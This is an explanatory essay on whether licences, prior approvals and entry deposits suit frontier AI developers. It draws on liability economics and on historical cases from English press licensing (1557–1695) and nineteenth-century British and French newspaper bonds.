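# Licences and entry deposits for frontier AI developers

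## What licences, approvals and deposits do

A licence is official permission that an activity legally requires and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. An entry deposit is money or securities that a newcomer lodges with an authority before starting, and can lose by breaking the rules or causing harm. Governments have long imposed such requirements on trades that they thought dangerous. Banks need licences today, new medicines need approval, and newspapers once had to lodge deposits. Some legislators and AI companies now want similar requirements for frontier developers, the organisations that train frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such controls are no longer only proposals, since the United States held back AI models in 2026.

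Everyday speech runs several different instruments together under the word "licensing", and much of the disagreement about AI turns on the differences between them.

### Four instruments

Registration is a duty to notify an authority that has no general power to refuse. Anyone who opens a café in England must register with the local council at least 28 days before trading. Registration is free and the council cannot refuse it, according to the Food Standards Agency's *register a food business*. Arun District Council's *Food premises registration* states that trading unregistered is an offence, punishable by a fine or up to two years in prison. Through registration, the council learns who is selling food and where.

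Licensing a person or firm goes further than registration, because the authority examines the applicant and may refuse. An aspiring lawyer in the United States must meet education and testing requirements, pay a fee and pass a character check. Once admitted, the lawyer can take on clients without asking permission for each case. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article on proposals for governing AI, describes registration as close to ticking a box, whereas licensing involves real review and deliberation before the authority grants permission.

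Prior approval covers a particular product or act. An aircraft manufacturer with a new design agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, on a set of ground and flight tests for prototypes. It may produce and sell the aircraft only after the agency has verified that the results meet federal rules. Each new design needs its own approval, however good the manufacturer's record. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal for regulating frontier models mainly on this procedure.

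Liability applies after harm has occurred. A driver who injures a pedestrian pays damages, and the prospect of paying gives drivers a reason to be careful beforehand. Under strict liability, the person who causes the harm always pays, whereas under a negligence rule they pay only if they took too little care.

Official names are a poor guide to which instrument is in use. Pesticide "registration" in the United States works as prior approval, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits in detail before approving it. A duty to disclose information can also work as a licence, or even a ban, if only a few firms can afford to comply. Different instruments may also apply within the same trade. In England, a business that sells meat or dairy products to other businesses may need approval, while a café needs only to register.

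### When liability fails: the judgment-proof problem

Governments need licences, approvals and deposits even when those who cause harm have to pay for it, partly because some of them cannot pay. A firm with assets of 10 that may cause harm of 100 has only 10 to lose. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay in full what a court orders.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how limited assets affect a firm's precautions. Suppose a firm with assets of 10 has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident with harm of 100, and a precaution costing 1 would halve that chance. The precaution would cut the expected harm from 5 to 2.5, so it is worth taking. But the firm can pay at most 10, so its expected payments would fall only from 0.5 to 0.25. That saving is a quarter of the precaution's cost, so the firm does not take it. More generally, if x is the cost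 of care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm, society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A firm under strict liability whose assets y are less than h minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care.

The firm also goes into business too readily. Suppose the activity earns it 3. Even with the precaution, care and expected harm total 3.5, so society would be better off without the activity. But the firm expects to pay only 0.5, so it expects a profit of 2.5. Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability altogether, which is a stronger incentive to take care than a somewhat smaller chance of paying.

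Voluntary insurance does not solve this problem, because a firm that bought cover for the full 100 would spend nine-tenths of its premium on losses it would never have borne. If governments make insurance compulsory, the firm pays for the expected harm through its premium. This also gives the firm a reason to be careful if the insurer can observe safety measures and charge less for them. Otherwise the insurer will charge careful and careless firms the same, and Shavell showed that an insured firm may then take less care than it would have taken with its own small assets at risk.

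He also considered liability for other parties (such as a parent company), criminal penalties, and direct safety regulation. Regulation addresses the lack of care directly, but only to the extent that the regulator knows which precautions to require. It also doesn't charge the firm for the harm that remains, so the firm still has too much incentive to enter the market.

### The three jobs of an entry deposit

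A company's entry deposit with a public authority secures payment, puts the company's own money at risk, and keeps out companies that cannot raise the sum. How much each of these effects matters varies with the company. A landlord who takes a month's rent before handing over the keys gets the same three effects on a smaller scale. If the tenant leaves owing money, the landlord already has some of it. The tenant looks after the flat to get the deposit back, and someone who cannot find the money does not move in.

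As security, the deposit lets an authority collect fines, or victims collect damages, even if the company has gone bankrupt or moved its assets out of reach. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, suspected that most rules requiring people to hold assets or insurance are motivated by the wish to compensate victims. He thought this a weak justification because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver money. In an American survey he cited, victims received 42 per cent of what defendants paid. An authority that can draw on a deposit may avoid part of that expense, at least where nobody disputes who caused the harm.

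The money at risk also changes behaviour. If the owners of the firm with assets of 10 must put in a further 40 as a deposit, the firm has 50 to lose. The precaution now saves it 1.25 in expected payments and costs 1, so it buys the precaution. It still enters the market, because the activity earns 3 and the precaution and expected payments together come to 2.25. It would stay out only if more than 80 were at stake. In this example, a deposit far smaller than the possible harm is enough to improve care, but not to correct the decision to enter. The same deposit does little to change the behaviour of a firm with reachable assets of 200, because that firm already stood to lose the whole 100.

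A firm has less incentive to be careful when the money at risk belongs to someone else. Under a surety bond, a third party promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the bonded firm breaks the rules or fails to pay. Victims may be just as sure of compensation, but the firm's caution depends on whether the surety monitors it or can recover the money from it. Deposits, bonds, insurance and minimum capital are all forms of financial assurance, the general term for proof that a firm can pay for harm, but they differ in whose money is at risk.

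The deposit's most contentious effect is that it keeps people out. Shavell analysed minimum asset requirements rather than deposits, but the same reasoning applies. People with the least to lose take the least care and enter most readily, so excluding them prevents some harm. But the requirement also excludes people whose activity would be worth having. Shavell's example in 1986 was a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss was about $100,000. A rule requiring assets of $2 million would exclude operators who were willing to pay that $100,000 and might have run the plant reasonably well.

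For this reason, the best minimum asset requirement in his later model is below the full harm. Someone whose assets fall just short of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so the loss from excluding that person exceeds the benefit. The model treats each person's assets as fixed, but companies can often raise capital. When they can, fewer worthwhile entrants drop out, and a higher requirement makes sense.

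### Frontier models, compute thresholds and open weights

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. The definition in *Certified Safe* requires only general capability near the state of the art, which is easier to establish because it involves comparing a model with others rather than making a finding about harm.

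A model starts as a structure of random numbers. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) describes how training on massive amounts of data turns it into a program that can help write software and solve mathematical problems. The numbers produced by training, called weights, determine how the model behaves and fit into what is effectively a single computer file.

Training requires so much arithmetic that it takes place in computing clusters, sites where thousands of specialised chips work together. If a training run takes 10^26 operations and one chip performs 10^15 a second, that chip alone would need about 3,200 years. Twenty thousand of them, running without a pause, would need 58 days. Many developers rent this capacity from cloud companies. In August 2024 *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million, compared with $600,000 for the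 largest investment up to 2017. These costs keep the number of frontier developers small, which is one reason people think entry requirements are practical.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) The threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it is only a rough stand-in for capability or danger. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* points out that further training on a narrower task, better instructions or a connection to other software can add substantially to what a finished model can do. A model under the threshold may thus become more capable than the regulator expected, and a harmless model may fall above it.

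How the developer releases the model matters as much as how it trains it. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. It can then watch for misuse, change the safeguards, and cut off access if an authority withdraws permission. It can also publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone may then download the model, alter it and run it on suitable machines elsewhere, and an order to the developer will not recover the copies. Theft of the weights has a similar result. *Certified Safe* treats it as equivalent to the thief having trained the model, without the cost. However, outside researchers have learned a good deal about large models by studying open ones, and an approval rule that stopped open release would slow that work.

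### Six questions for any gate

Licensing regimes for a sixteenth-century printer and a twenty-first-century AI company look very different on paper, but answering the same six questions shows what each one does.

1. Who or what must pass the gate? It may be a person, a firm, a product or a place. In AI the candidates include the developer, the individual model and the data centre.
2. At which moment? Smith distinguishes the setting up of hardware, the training of the model and its deployment, meaning its release into use. A gate at deployment alone comes too late to stop the theft of a model that already exists.
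3. Who decides? It could be a ministry, an independent agency, a court or a private body. Smith noted in January 2024 that expertise in machine learning sat mainly in industry and universities, and that the American federal government lacked it.
4. Against what standard? Some authorities apply published tests. Others decide case by case, as the US Treasury does with some licences for transactions that sanctions would otherwise forbid. Tests before sale work best when they resemble actual use, as car crash tests do, and a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate.
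5. What appeal is there? A refused applicant may or may not receive reasons, or be able to take the decision to a court. It also matters whether the applicant can carry on in the meantime, and what happens if the authority never answers.
6. What does it cost to enter? The fee is often the smallest item. A deposit, specialist staff, testing and months of delay can all cost more.

Entry requirements can favour incumbents, the firms already in the market when the requirements take effect, because many compliance costs do not shrink with the size of the firm. If compliance costs 5 a year, a company with revenue of 1,000 spends 0.5 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of 20 spends 25 per cent. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, in which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarises the law review article, warns that licensing could burden actors with few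 resources, impede useful safety research and consolidate the market around a handful of companies.

The article adds that a rule can favour incumbents even while it serves a legitimate public purpose. Regulatory capture means the bending of a rule or regulator to the interests of the firms it governs. A benefit to incumbents is grounds for suspecting capture, but establishing it also requires evidence of influence, such as who drafted the standard or whom the regulator chose to excuse.

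High entry costs may also lead people to bypass entry requirements. Underground activity needs permission but goes on without it and without the authority's knowledge. It may be reckless or harmless. Avoidance stays within the law, for example by moving abroad or keeping a training run just under the compute threshold. In either case, the official list of licence holders understates how much activity is going on. A fall in their number may mean that fewer people are doing the work, or only that fewer are applying for licences.

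## Licensing of printing in England, 1557 to 1695

A printer in England in the 1660s needed a licence to be in the trade and prior approval for each book. The Crown and Parliament had built up these controls over about a century. They left much of the enforcement to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders, whose leading members profited from the rules. Parliament let the system lapse in 1695, mostly for reasons that had little to do with free speech.

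### How a book became lawful

The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* contains the system in its mature form. A new book went through four stages.

1. Approval. The author or publisher took the manuscript to a licenser. The Lord Chancellor and senior judges approved law books, the secretaries of state approved works on history and politics, and the Earl Marshal approved heraldry. Everything else, from divinity to medicine, went to the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London, or to the head of a university if the book was to be printed there. The licenser certified that nothing in it, including the preface and dedication, offended against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good morals. He could keep a copy to make sure that nobody altered the text later.
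2. Registration. The publisher entered the book in the Stationers' Company's register. Entry also secured the "copy", meaning the exclusive right to print the work.
3. Printing. Only an authorised master printer could print it. The Act capped their number at twenty, besides the King's printers and those of the universities, and let deaths and departures bring the existing number down. The archbishop and the bishop filled vacancies. A master could keep two presses, or three if he had held high office in the Company.
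4. Inspection. The Company's Master and Wardens, accompanied by a constable, could search houses and shops at any time if they had reason to suspect printing there. Royal messengers with a warrant could do the same. If the printer had no licence to show, the searchers seized the sheets and took the offenders before a justice, who had to jail them until trial.

A printer was barred from his trade for three years after a first offence and for life after a second. Judges could add fines, prison or corporal punishment "not extending to Life or Limb". The Act also required a carpenter who built a press, a smith who forged its ironwork or a founder who cast type to tell the Company first, or pay a £5 penalty.

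Parliament set no deadline for the licenser's answer and no limit on his fee, and it provided no appeal against a refusal. It exempted some favoured people, including a stationer named John Streater, who was allowed to carry on printing as if the Act did not exist.

### The bargain with the Stationers' Company

Queen Mary's charter of 1557 allowed only members of the Stationers' Company and people with royal permission to print in England. According to *The Records of the Worshipful Company of Stationers*, it also empowered the Company to search for unlicensed books and destroy them. Some historians regard the charter as an instrument of censorship because its preamble complained of heresy and sedition. Others regard it as an ordinary trade privilege for a guild. In *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, Deazley (2008) is sceptical of the censorship account, noting that Elizabeth,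 a Protestant, confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to "sound catholic doctrine".

The benefits went mainly to a few people inside the Company. Authors were not members and could not own a copy, and the Crown granted patents for whole classes of books to favoured stationers. By 1577 at most ten of them controlled the most profitable titles, including Bibles, law books, almanacs and the ABC. Rival printers complained that these patents hurt about 175 of them, as Deazley (2008) recounts in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*. Their leader, John Wolfe, printed the protected books in defiance of the patents and went to prison in 1582. His dispute ended when he admitted his error and received membership of the Company and a share in the ABC patent.

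Other printers continued to challenge the patents. In February 1586 Robert Bourne, sued over the patent for the Latin grammar, asked for a trial of whether such patents were lawful, but never got one. In May the Company's leaders petitioned the Privy Council, arguing that heresy and treason would spread if anyone could print, but that the danger would disappear "if onlie knowne men doo prynte". Seven weeks later Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges, issued a decree that upheld the patents. It confined presses to London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge, and stopped the use of recently built presses until the number of printers had fallen. It also made breaking the Company's own rules an offence against the state.

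The Company authorised spending in 1584 to obtain a measure like the 1586 decree, and petitioned weeks before the decree was issued. This is better evidence of regulatory capture than the incumbents' gains alone. Harvey, a New Zealand judge, goes further and treats the decrees of 1586 and 1637 as trade regulation made at the Company's request. But the government also had its own motives. Catholic and Puritan books were attacking Elizabeth's church settlement, and the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted himself and the Bishop of London to control licensing, as the 1586 decree provided.

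In 1637 Star Chamber went further by naming the twenty permitted master printers, making entry in the register compulsory and banning imports of books in English. Anyone else who worked a press faced the pillory and a whipping through London. *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (Deazley, 2008) cites the literary historian Joseph Loewenstein, who found that all but two of the decree's provisions served the London stationers' monopolies.

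The arrangement lapsed during the revolution, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber in July 1641, and for two years printers could print more or less what they liked. Journeymen, trained workers who had served masters for wages, opened their own shops. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 2009) describes how the Company worked hard to show the new regime that it could be useful. This led to an order of June 1643 under which Parliament appointed the licensers and the Company again did the searching. According to its full title, in a copy catalogued under Parliament, the order authorised the Company to seize books that infringed its members' registered copies. The Company's clerk became the licenser for small pamphlets, according to the list on British History Online.

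### The printer's £300 bond

In 1566 Star Chamber ordered everyone in the book trade to enter into recognizances, which were formal promises to pay the Queen a sum if they broke the rules. The order, reprinted alongside a *Proclamation against Erroneous Books (1530)*, let her commissioners set the amount and require other people to guarantee payment.

The decree of 1637 set the bond at £300. Each master printer had ten days to give it, with sureties, and later entrants had to do so before using a press (Rushworth, *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*). Parliament kept the figure in its 1662 Act. The sum was large compared with the Act's £5 penalty for failing to give notice of a new press.

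The £300 was closer to a surety bond than an entry deposit, because a printer did not hand it over in advance. A man with little money could still enter the trade if people with property would vouch for him, and they then had reason to watch what he printed. Anyone without such backers could not enter, even if one of the twenty places was free.

The bond secured obedience to the licensers and did nothing for people whom a book might harm. A printer broke its terms by printing even a harmless book without a licence, but not by printing a libellous one that the licenser had approved by mistake. Only printers whom the authorities had already admitted signed the bond, so it did not bind the owners of secret presses.

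### Unlicensed printing

For much of the period, the rules were often not followed. Deazley reports that the bibliographer W. W. Greg counted only about 50 official licences among 1,600 entries (3 per cent) in the Company's register from 1557 to 1571. The historian Cyndia Clegg found official approval for 7 per cent of entries in the 1570s and 42 per cent in the 1580s. Greg estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of books printed in London between 1576 and 1640 were entered in the register at all.

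Most unlicensed printing was ordinary business that did not concern the government, so the remaining third should not be assumed to be subversive. Entry became compulsory only in 1637, and the stationers seem to have thought they needed official approval only for religious, political or foreign works. Deazley also cites Clegg's estimate that the authorities tried to suppress, or punish someone for, fewer than 1 per cent of the books published between 1603 and 1625.

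A few determined printers kept working despite enforcement. In April 1588 the Company's officers destroyed the press of Robert Waldegrave, who had been printing Puritan books in London. This ended his lawful business, but by October he was printing the Marprelate tracts, a series of pseudonymous satires on the bishops, at a secret press outside the city. His collaborators moved it from house to house across the Midlands. Officers caught the printers near Manchester in August 1589, but another tract appeared the following month.

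The authorities understood that their own limits on the trade helped to supply secret presses with workers. Both the 1637 decree and the 1662 Act attributed "secret Printing in corners" partly to journeymen who could not find work, and both made employment compulsory as a remedy. Under the Act, a master without a journeyman had to hire one who asked for work, even if he didn't need one, or pay £5. A journeyman who refused a job faced at least three months in jail.

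After the controls collapsed in 1641, open publishing surged. *Newspapers*, an encyclopaedia article of 1860, lists more than twenty titles that appeared within about five years, most of them weekly. Parliament meant its order of 1643 to stop this, and conceded in the preamble that its earlier orders had "taken little or no effect" (British History Online, *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, 1911). Some of the growth was due to the approach of civil war, which would have raised the demand for news under any rules.

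The government used stronger laws than licensing against the books it feared most. In October 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the official in charge of the press, raided John Twyn's shop and found him printing a book that justified rebellion against the King. Twyn refused to name the author. A court convicted him of treason in February 1664, and he was hanged, drawn and quartered. The Licensing Act had helped the government look for presses, but it allowed no such penalty, and printers feared the law of treason most.

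The controls were harder to enforce against foreign printers. Parliament allowed the Act to lapse in 1679, during a crisis over whether Charles II's Catholic brother should succeed him, and newspapers multiplied. In 1680 the King issued a proclamation against unlicensed news. According to the encyclopaedia, severe punishments then frightened English printers into submission, and Dutch printers took over the business, smuggling news pamphlets past customs officers.

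### The arguments for and against licensing

In 1662, Charles II's Secretary of State told the Commons that the liberty of the press had been "a great Occasion of the late Rebellion", meaning the recent civil war. The King considered the licensing bill more important to the country's peace than anything except the bill for the armed forces. He could already ban particular books and punish printers after publication. In *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, Deazley (2008) explains that the government wanted to control a book's contents before it reached readers, which neither method allowed.

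Supporters of control also disagreed about who should run it. L'Estrange thought the Stationers' Company unfit to do so because its members profited from the illegal trade. He complained that the Act expected them "to Prosecute their own Agents, and to Punish Themselves". The solution he favoured created a new conflict of interest. When he became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, he gained wide powers to license books, and the Crown gave him a monopoly over printed news in return for his services.

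The most famous objection, John Milton's *Areopagitica*, had come two decades earlier, in 1644. Milton wrote it against the 1643 order and published it without a licence, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes. He argued that people become virtuous by meeting bad ideas and rejecting them, so shielding adults from books does them no good. He also thought that truth would win an open contest with falsehood, but that a licenser might suppress a truth because it was unfamiliar.

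Milton also made practical arguments against licensing that had less to do with religion. He argued that the work required exceptionally learned people, who would hate spending their days reading other men's manuscripts, so the job would fall to the ignorant or the lazy. An author who improved a text during printing would have to go back for permission each time. The order was also failing to achieve its purpose, because a royalist newspaper was still circulating in London. Milton suspected that booksellers who had lost their monopolies had used Parliament's fears to recover them.

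Milton wanted some regulation of the press. He accepted that printers should put names on books and that the authorities could punish harmful works after publication, and he refused to extend toleration to Catholicism. His arguments did not persuade Parliament, which passed further licensing measures in 1647 and 1649.

The philosopher John Locke's memorandum of 1694 was less eloquent but much closer to the decision that ended licensing. Locke thought a man should be free to print whatever he might say aloud, and should answer in court for either if he broke the law. He objected to "gagging a man, for fear he should talk heresy or sedition" (quoted in Free Speech History's *1695*). He also disliked the power to search people's houses on suspicion.

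Most of the memorandum, however, attacked the Company's business. Locke complained that its monopoly on classical authors produced inaccurate, badly printed editions at "excessive rates". He found it absurd that anyone should own the right to print writers who had died before printing existed. He thought publishers who bought work from living authors deserved protection, but only for a fixed period, perhaps 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

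The Company had answered part of this in its petition of 1586. It argued that the first printer of a book paid the author and bore the other costs of producing it, while a rival could copy the result for nothing, so fewer new books would appear without some protection. That was a good argument for copyright in new works, but not for a permanent monopoly on Latin poets or a cap on the number of printers.

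### Why the Act lapsed in 1695

The Act needed periodic renewal. In January 1695 a Commons committee recommended renewing it along with other expiring laws, but on 11 February the House rejected its renewal without a formal vote. The Lords added it back to the laws to be renewed. On 17 April Edward Clarke, an MP and close friend of Locke, presented the Commons' reasons for refusing, and the Lords gave way the next day.

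The first reason the Commons gave, according to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*, was that the Act had "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". Ordinary courts could punish seditious writers without it. The Commons also objected that, in the book trade, the Act restrained people from working, allowed the Company to abuse the register, and supported the monopoly on classical authors that Locke had complained about.

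Other objections concerned administrative defects. The Act set no fee for a licence, so a licenser could charge what he liked. Importers had to bring books through London, where a customs officer could not open a package of books until a scholar chosen by the bishops and a member of the Company were present. The Act set no deadline for them to attend, so an importer could go bankrupt while his stock rotted in the warehouse. The officer also could not know whether a package contained books, and so whether the rule applied, until he had opened it.

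The historian J. P. Kenyon attributed MPs' decision to problems with the Company's control of the trade "rather than any abstract love of freedom". The two Houses also quarrelled over procedure, because the Act imposed fines and the Commons denied that the Lords could initiate such measures. A replacement bill for regulating printing was still in committee on 3 April, according to the *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. It had not passed when the session closed in May and the old Act expired. Two years later, after a newspaper report that seemed to damage government credit, the Commons allowed a member to introduce a bill to license news, but then rejected it.

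The results were clearest in newspapers. Three London papers that came out several times a week, the *Flying Post*, the *Post Boy* and the *Post Man*, began in 1695, and the first English daily, the *Daily Courant*, followed in 1702. Printers could now set up outside London, and Norwich had a newspaper by 1701. The number of printing firms grew more slowly. London had about 50 printers in 1695, well over the legal limit of twenty, and the printer Samuel Negus listed 75 printing houses there in 1724.

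The Company lost its legal control of the trade and spent years lobbying for a replacement. It eventually got the Statute of Anne of 1710, the first copyright act, which protected books without requiring anyone to approve their contents. The government turned to prosecuting people for seditious libel, which came to cover almost any published criticism of the authorities. Gale notes that the penalties could include expensive bonds for good behaviour. Printers no longer had to give security before opening a shop, although Parliament taxed newspapers from 1712 and required bonds from their publishers a century later.

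## Newspaper bonds and caution money, 1819 to 1881 and after

Britain ended book licensing in 1695, but in 1819 Parliament set a financial condition for publishing cheap political papers. The publisher had to sign a bond and find other people to guarantee it, so that the Crown could collect its fine if a court convicted him of libel. In the same year France made the owners of political papers deposit the security in advance, which English writers called caution money. Neither requirement involved an official reading the paper before it appeared. Britain repealed its bond in 1869 and France repealed its deposit in 1881. Both requirements were hardest on publishers with little capital, and in Britain many publishers never complied.

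### The British bond of 1819

In August 1819 cavalry charged a crowd demanding parliamentary reform in Manchester and killed several people. By the end of the year the UK Parliament had passed six laws against disorder, known as the Six Acts. One of them, the *Newspaper and Stamp Duties Act*, dealt with the cheap press. In its preamble, Parliament complained of papers that stirred up contempt for the government and religion, and that came out "in great Numbers, and at very small Prices".

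The bond applied to any paper or pamphlet containing news, or comment on news or on "any Matter in Church or State", if it was no longer than two sheets of 21 by 17 inches or cost less than sixpence. Publishers of such material could avoid the bond only by printing more than two sheets and charging at least sixpence.

Everyone else had to give a bond before publishing, of £300 for a paper printed in London or within twenty miles of it and £200 elsewhere. Two or three other people had to guarantee the same amount between them, and a judge or magistrate had to accept that they were able to pay. Nobody paid anything at this stage. If a court later convicted the publisher of blasphemous or seditious libel and fined him, the Crown could recover the fine from him or his guarantors, up to the amount of the bond.

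If a guarantor had to pay any of the bond, or went bankrupt, the stamp commissioners could demand a new one, and the publisher had to stop publishing until he had given it. A guarantor could also withdraw on twenty days' notice, and the publisher again had to stop until he had replaced the bond, even if no court had convicted him of anything.

Publishing without a bond carried a penalty of £20 for each offence. Two magistrates could impose it, and could send anyone who failed to pay to jail for up to six months. To appeal, a publisher had to give security for the penalty and costs.

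The same Act extended the newspaper stamp duty to cheap periodicals of political comment. In the 1830s the duty was fourpence a copy, less a discount. A publisher needed to find guarantors for the bond only once, as long as they stayed solvent and willing. But he paid the duty on every copy and had to pass it on to readers, so a weekly paper for labourers could not stay cheap.

The stamp commissioners administered both. They received lists of the bonds, and the printer or publisher of each paper had to send them a signed copy within six days or forfeit £100. Parliament also tried to prevent evasion. Periodicals had to print their price, and nobody could sell a sixpenny one for less during its first two months. Small or cheap monthlies had to come out within two days of the first of the month, presumably to stop publishers from staggering several of them to make what was in effect a weekly.

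### The arguments of 1819

Supporters of the bond gave two reasons for it. A speaker in the Lords, quoted in the Monthly Repository, said the clause was there to secure the payment of fines. According to George Lamb, who opposed the bill, its supporters also wanted to keep the press away from "persons of desperate character" and in the hands of men with property and a position to lose.

Lamb attacked the second reason in the Commons on 22 December, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He called the bond a censorship by wealth, because it stopped a poor man from publishing anything, however sound his principles, while a rich man could publish whatever libels he liked at the risk of a few hundred pounds. Lamb asked MPs to picture the young Edmund Burke, later one of the writers they most admired, begging a miserly acquaintance to act as his guarantor.

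He also explained that a friend might trust the writer with his fortune and still refuse, because nobody could define libel and no amount of care could rule it out. A court had recently imprisoned an editor over a paragraph that the owners of his paper had inserted without his knowledge and against his wishes.

Another MP, Cooper, denied that the bond was censorship. He argued that publishers could print what they chose, and only had to give security beforehand that they would abide by the decision of a judge and jury. The bond did differ from the system of 1662, under which a printer forfeited his bond by printing even a harmless book without permission. But Cooper's argument did not answer Lamb's complaint about people who could find no guarantor.

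John Calcraft doubted that the country needed the measure. Publicans already gave bonds to keep order in their houses, but those bonds were for £10 and covered an offence that everyone understood. He pointed to official figures showing that the government had started no prosecutions for blasphemous or seditious libel in 1818, and that the cases tried in 1819 had ended in convictions. Those figures are relevant to whether juries would convict, but they do not show whether convicted publishers could pay, which was the problem the bond was supposed to solve.

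In 1830 Parliament raised the bond to £400 in London and £300 elsewhere, and extended it to libels on private individuals. The bond now secured damages as well as fines, so a person defamed by a newspaper might also benefit.

### The unstamped papers, 1830 to 1836

From 1830, radical publishers challenged the stamp duty by selling unstamped papers. Anyone who did so had little reason to appear before a magistrate with two guarantors, so the bond did not reach the publishers Parliament had most wanted to control.

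The best known of these papers was the *Poor Man's Guardian*, published by Henry Hetherington. The British Newspaper Archive quotes a historian who calls it the "leading organ of the unstamped struggle". It attacked the Church and the middle class, and opposed the Reform Bill, which widened the franchise in 1832, as a betrayal of the people. According to Spartacus Educational's page on the paper, its circulation had reached 22,000 by 1833, and two-thirds of the copies sold outside London.

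The authorities prosecuted the sellers. In July 1832 the MP Joseph Hume told the Commons of an official return listing 77 people imprisoned for selling unstamped papers. Hansard records his complaint that one London police court gave seven days for the offence and another gave two months. According to the Peel Web, a teaching site on the period, the total for the whole campaign was almost 800, and the prosecutions made the papers popular. Spartacus Educational reports that 25 of Hetherington's forty agents went to prison within three years.

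Nobody knows how large the illegal trade became, because the government could count the stamps that legal papers bought but had no such record for illegal ones. Spartacus Educational's *1815 Stamp Act* reports an estimate from the time that the six leading unstamped papers had a combined circulation of 200,000 by 1836. It also claims that the top two sold more copies in a day than *The Times* did in a week.

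The tax receipts are firmer evidence, though less dramatic. Thomas Spring Rice, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons that the duty had brought in £483,000 in 1831 and £455,000 in 1835, a fall of about 6 per cent. This fits with some readers having moved to unstamped papers. But Charles Barclay, who opposed him in the debate, said the stamped papers had grown by an estimated 16 per cent in recent years.

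Spring Rice proposed in 1836 to cut the newspaper stamp duty to a penny. Hansard's *Stamp Duty on Newspapers* records a long argument over whether the money would be better spent on cheaper soap. Sir Charles Knightley, who favoured cheaper soap, claimed that the poor did not need cheaper papers. He had sent someone to a London coffee shop, where a penny-halfpenny bought a good cup of coffee and a look at every London newspaper. Barclay was franker, and worried that cheap papers addressed people who had no vote but did have physical force. He said everyone with a vote could already see a newspaper.

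When the government lowered the duty, in September 1836 according to The Spectator, it also tightened enforcement. According to a contemporary summary of the clauses proposed that year, reproduced in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, newspapers would have to send the Stamp Office two signed copies of each issue within three days or pay £100 for every failure. The copies would serve as evidence in court for two years. Officials would be able to leave legal papers at a publisher's declared address instead of handing them to him in person.

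The rules for printers tightened too. According to Hansard, a speaker told the Commons in July that a printer who received a hundred stamped sheets and a thousand unstamped ones would break the law by printing them all, and that the Stamp Office would not have to warn him first. The Act also required a declaration naming each newspaper's printer, publisher and owner. Omitting it could cost £50.

The Peel Web describes the aim as taking unstamped papers off the streets while allowing legal ones to reach more readers. Few unstamped papers survived the change. Because the government made it cheaper to obey the law and increased the penalties for breaking it at the same time, we cannot tell from this episode which measure had more effect.

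### What the stamped newspapers wanted

Critics accused the established papers of welcoming the stamp duty because it kept competitors away. One told the Commons that the tax was "a charter to the existing newspapers". As Hansard reports the speech, stamp duty, paper duty, printing and distribution took fivepence-halfpenny of every sevenpenny copy. Together with the expense of reporting and foreign news, this meant that a new morning paper needed capital of £30,000 to £40,000.

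A London bond of £400 was little more than 1 per cent of the cost of starting a morning paper, and the paper's owners could easily find guarantors. But the same bond could prevent someone from starting a small weekly.

Some evidence suggests that the owners were content. Knightley remarked in 1836 that none of *The Times*, the *Standard*, the *Morning Post* and the *Morning Herald* had asked for a lower duty, though he was arguing against the cut and so had reason to stress their silence. The *Globe*, which supported the government, had warned that cheap papers would deal in anger and envy and keep the Attorney General busy.

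The owners did object to a different part of the bill. In May 1836 the printers and proprietors of several London dailies petitioned against a double duty on very large sheets. In the petition, which Hansard prints, they said the duty would stop them publishing double-sized issues, for which they had bought machinery. They also pointed out that the proposed limit would spare the *Morning Chronicle*, a rival that supported the government.

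Spring Rice answered that he had simply told his officials to measure the largest newspaper in London. When the owners complained that fixed dimensions would disrupt their machinery, he had changed the limit to an area of 1,530 square inches, largely at their suggestion. He admitted telling them that the existing arrangement favoured a monopoly.

The petition shows large publishers resisting a rule that would have cost them money and negotiating its details with the minister. It does not show them lobbying to keep small papers out. But they did argue that the value of their property already served as security for their good conduct, which is the reasoning behind an entry deposit.

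### A bond that few people wanted to enforce

Parliament abolished the compulsory newspaper stamp in 1855 but left the bond in place, though many publishers assumed it had lapsed. The encyclopaedia article *Newspapers* noted in 1860 that official returns listed publications that none of their readers would have called newspapers, because the old definitions still had legal force.

The Board of Inland Revenue was responsible for enforcing the bond requirement, although it no longer collected any tax from the papers. Thomas Milner Gibson, an MP who campaigned for repeal, told the Commons in 1867 that the Board applied the bond only to papers that would formerly have paid the stamp duty, and left other cheap political pamphlets alone. Hansard also records the Attorney General confirming that officials "never stirred" until a member of the public reported a breach.

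The people who reported breaches often had personal motives. Some had given bonds themselves and resented neighbours who did the same business without one. Milner Gibson said a year later that prosecutions often began with petty jealousy or a wish to harm the owner of a rival paper. He did not blame the Board, which knew nothing about newspapers and had to rely on what people told it.

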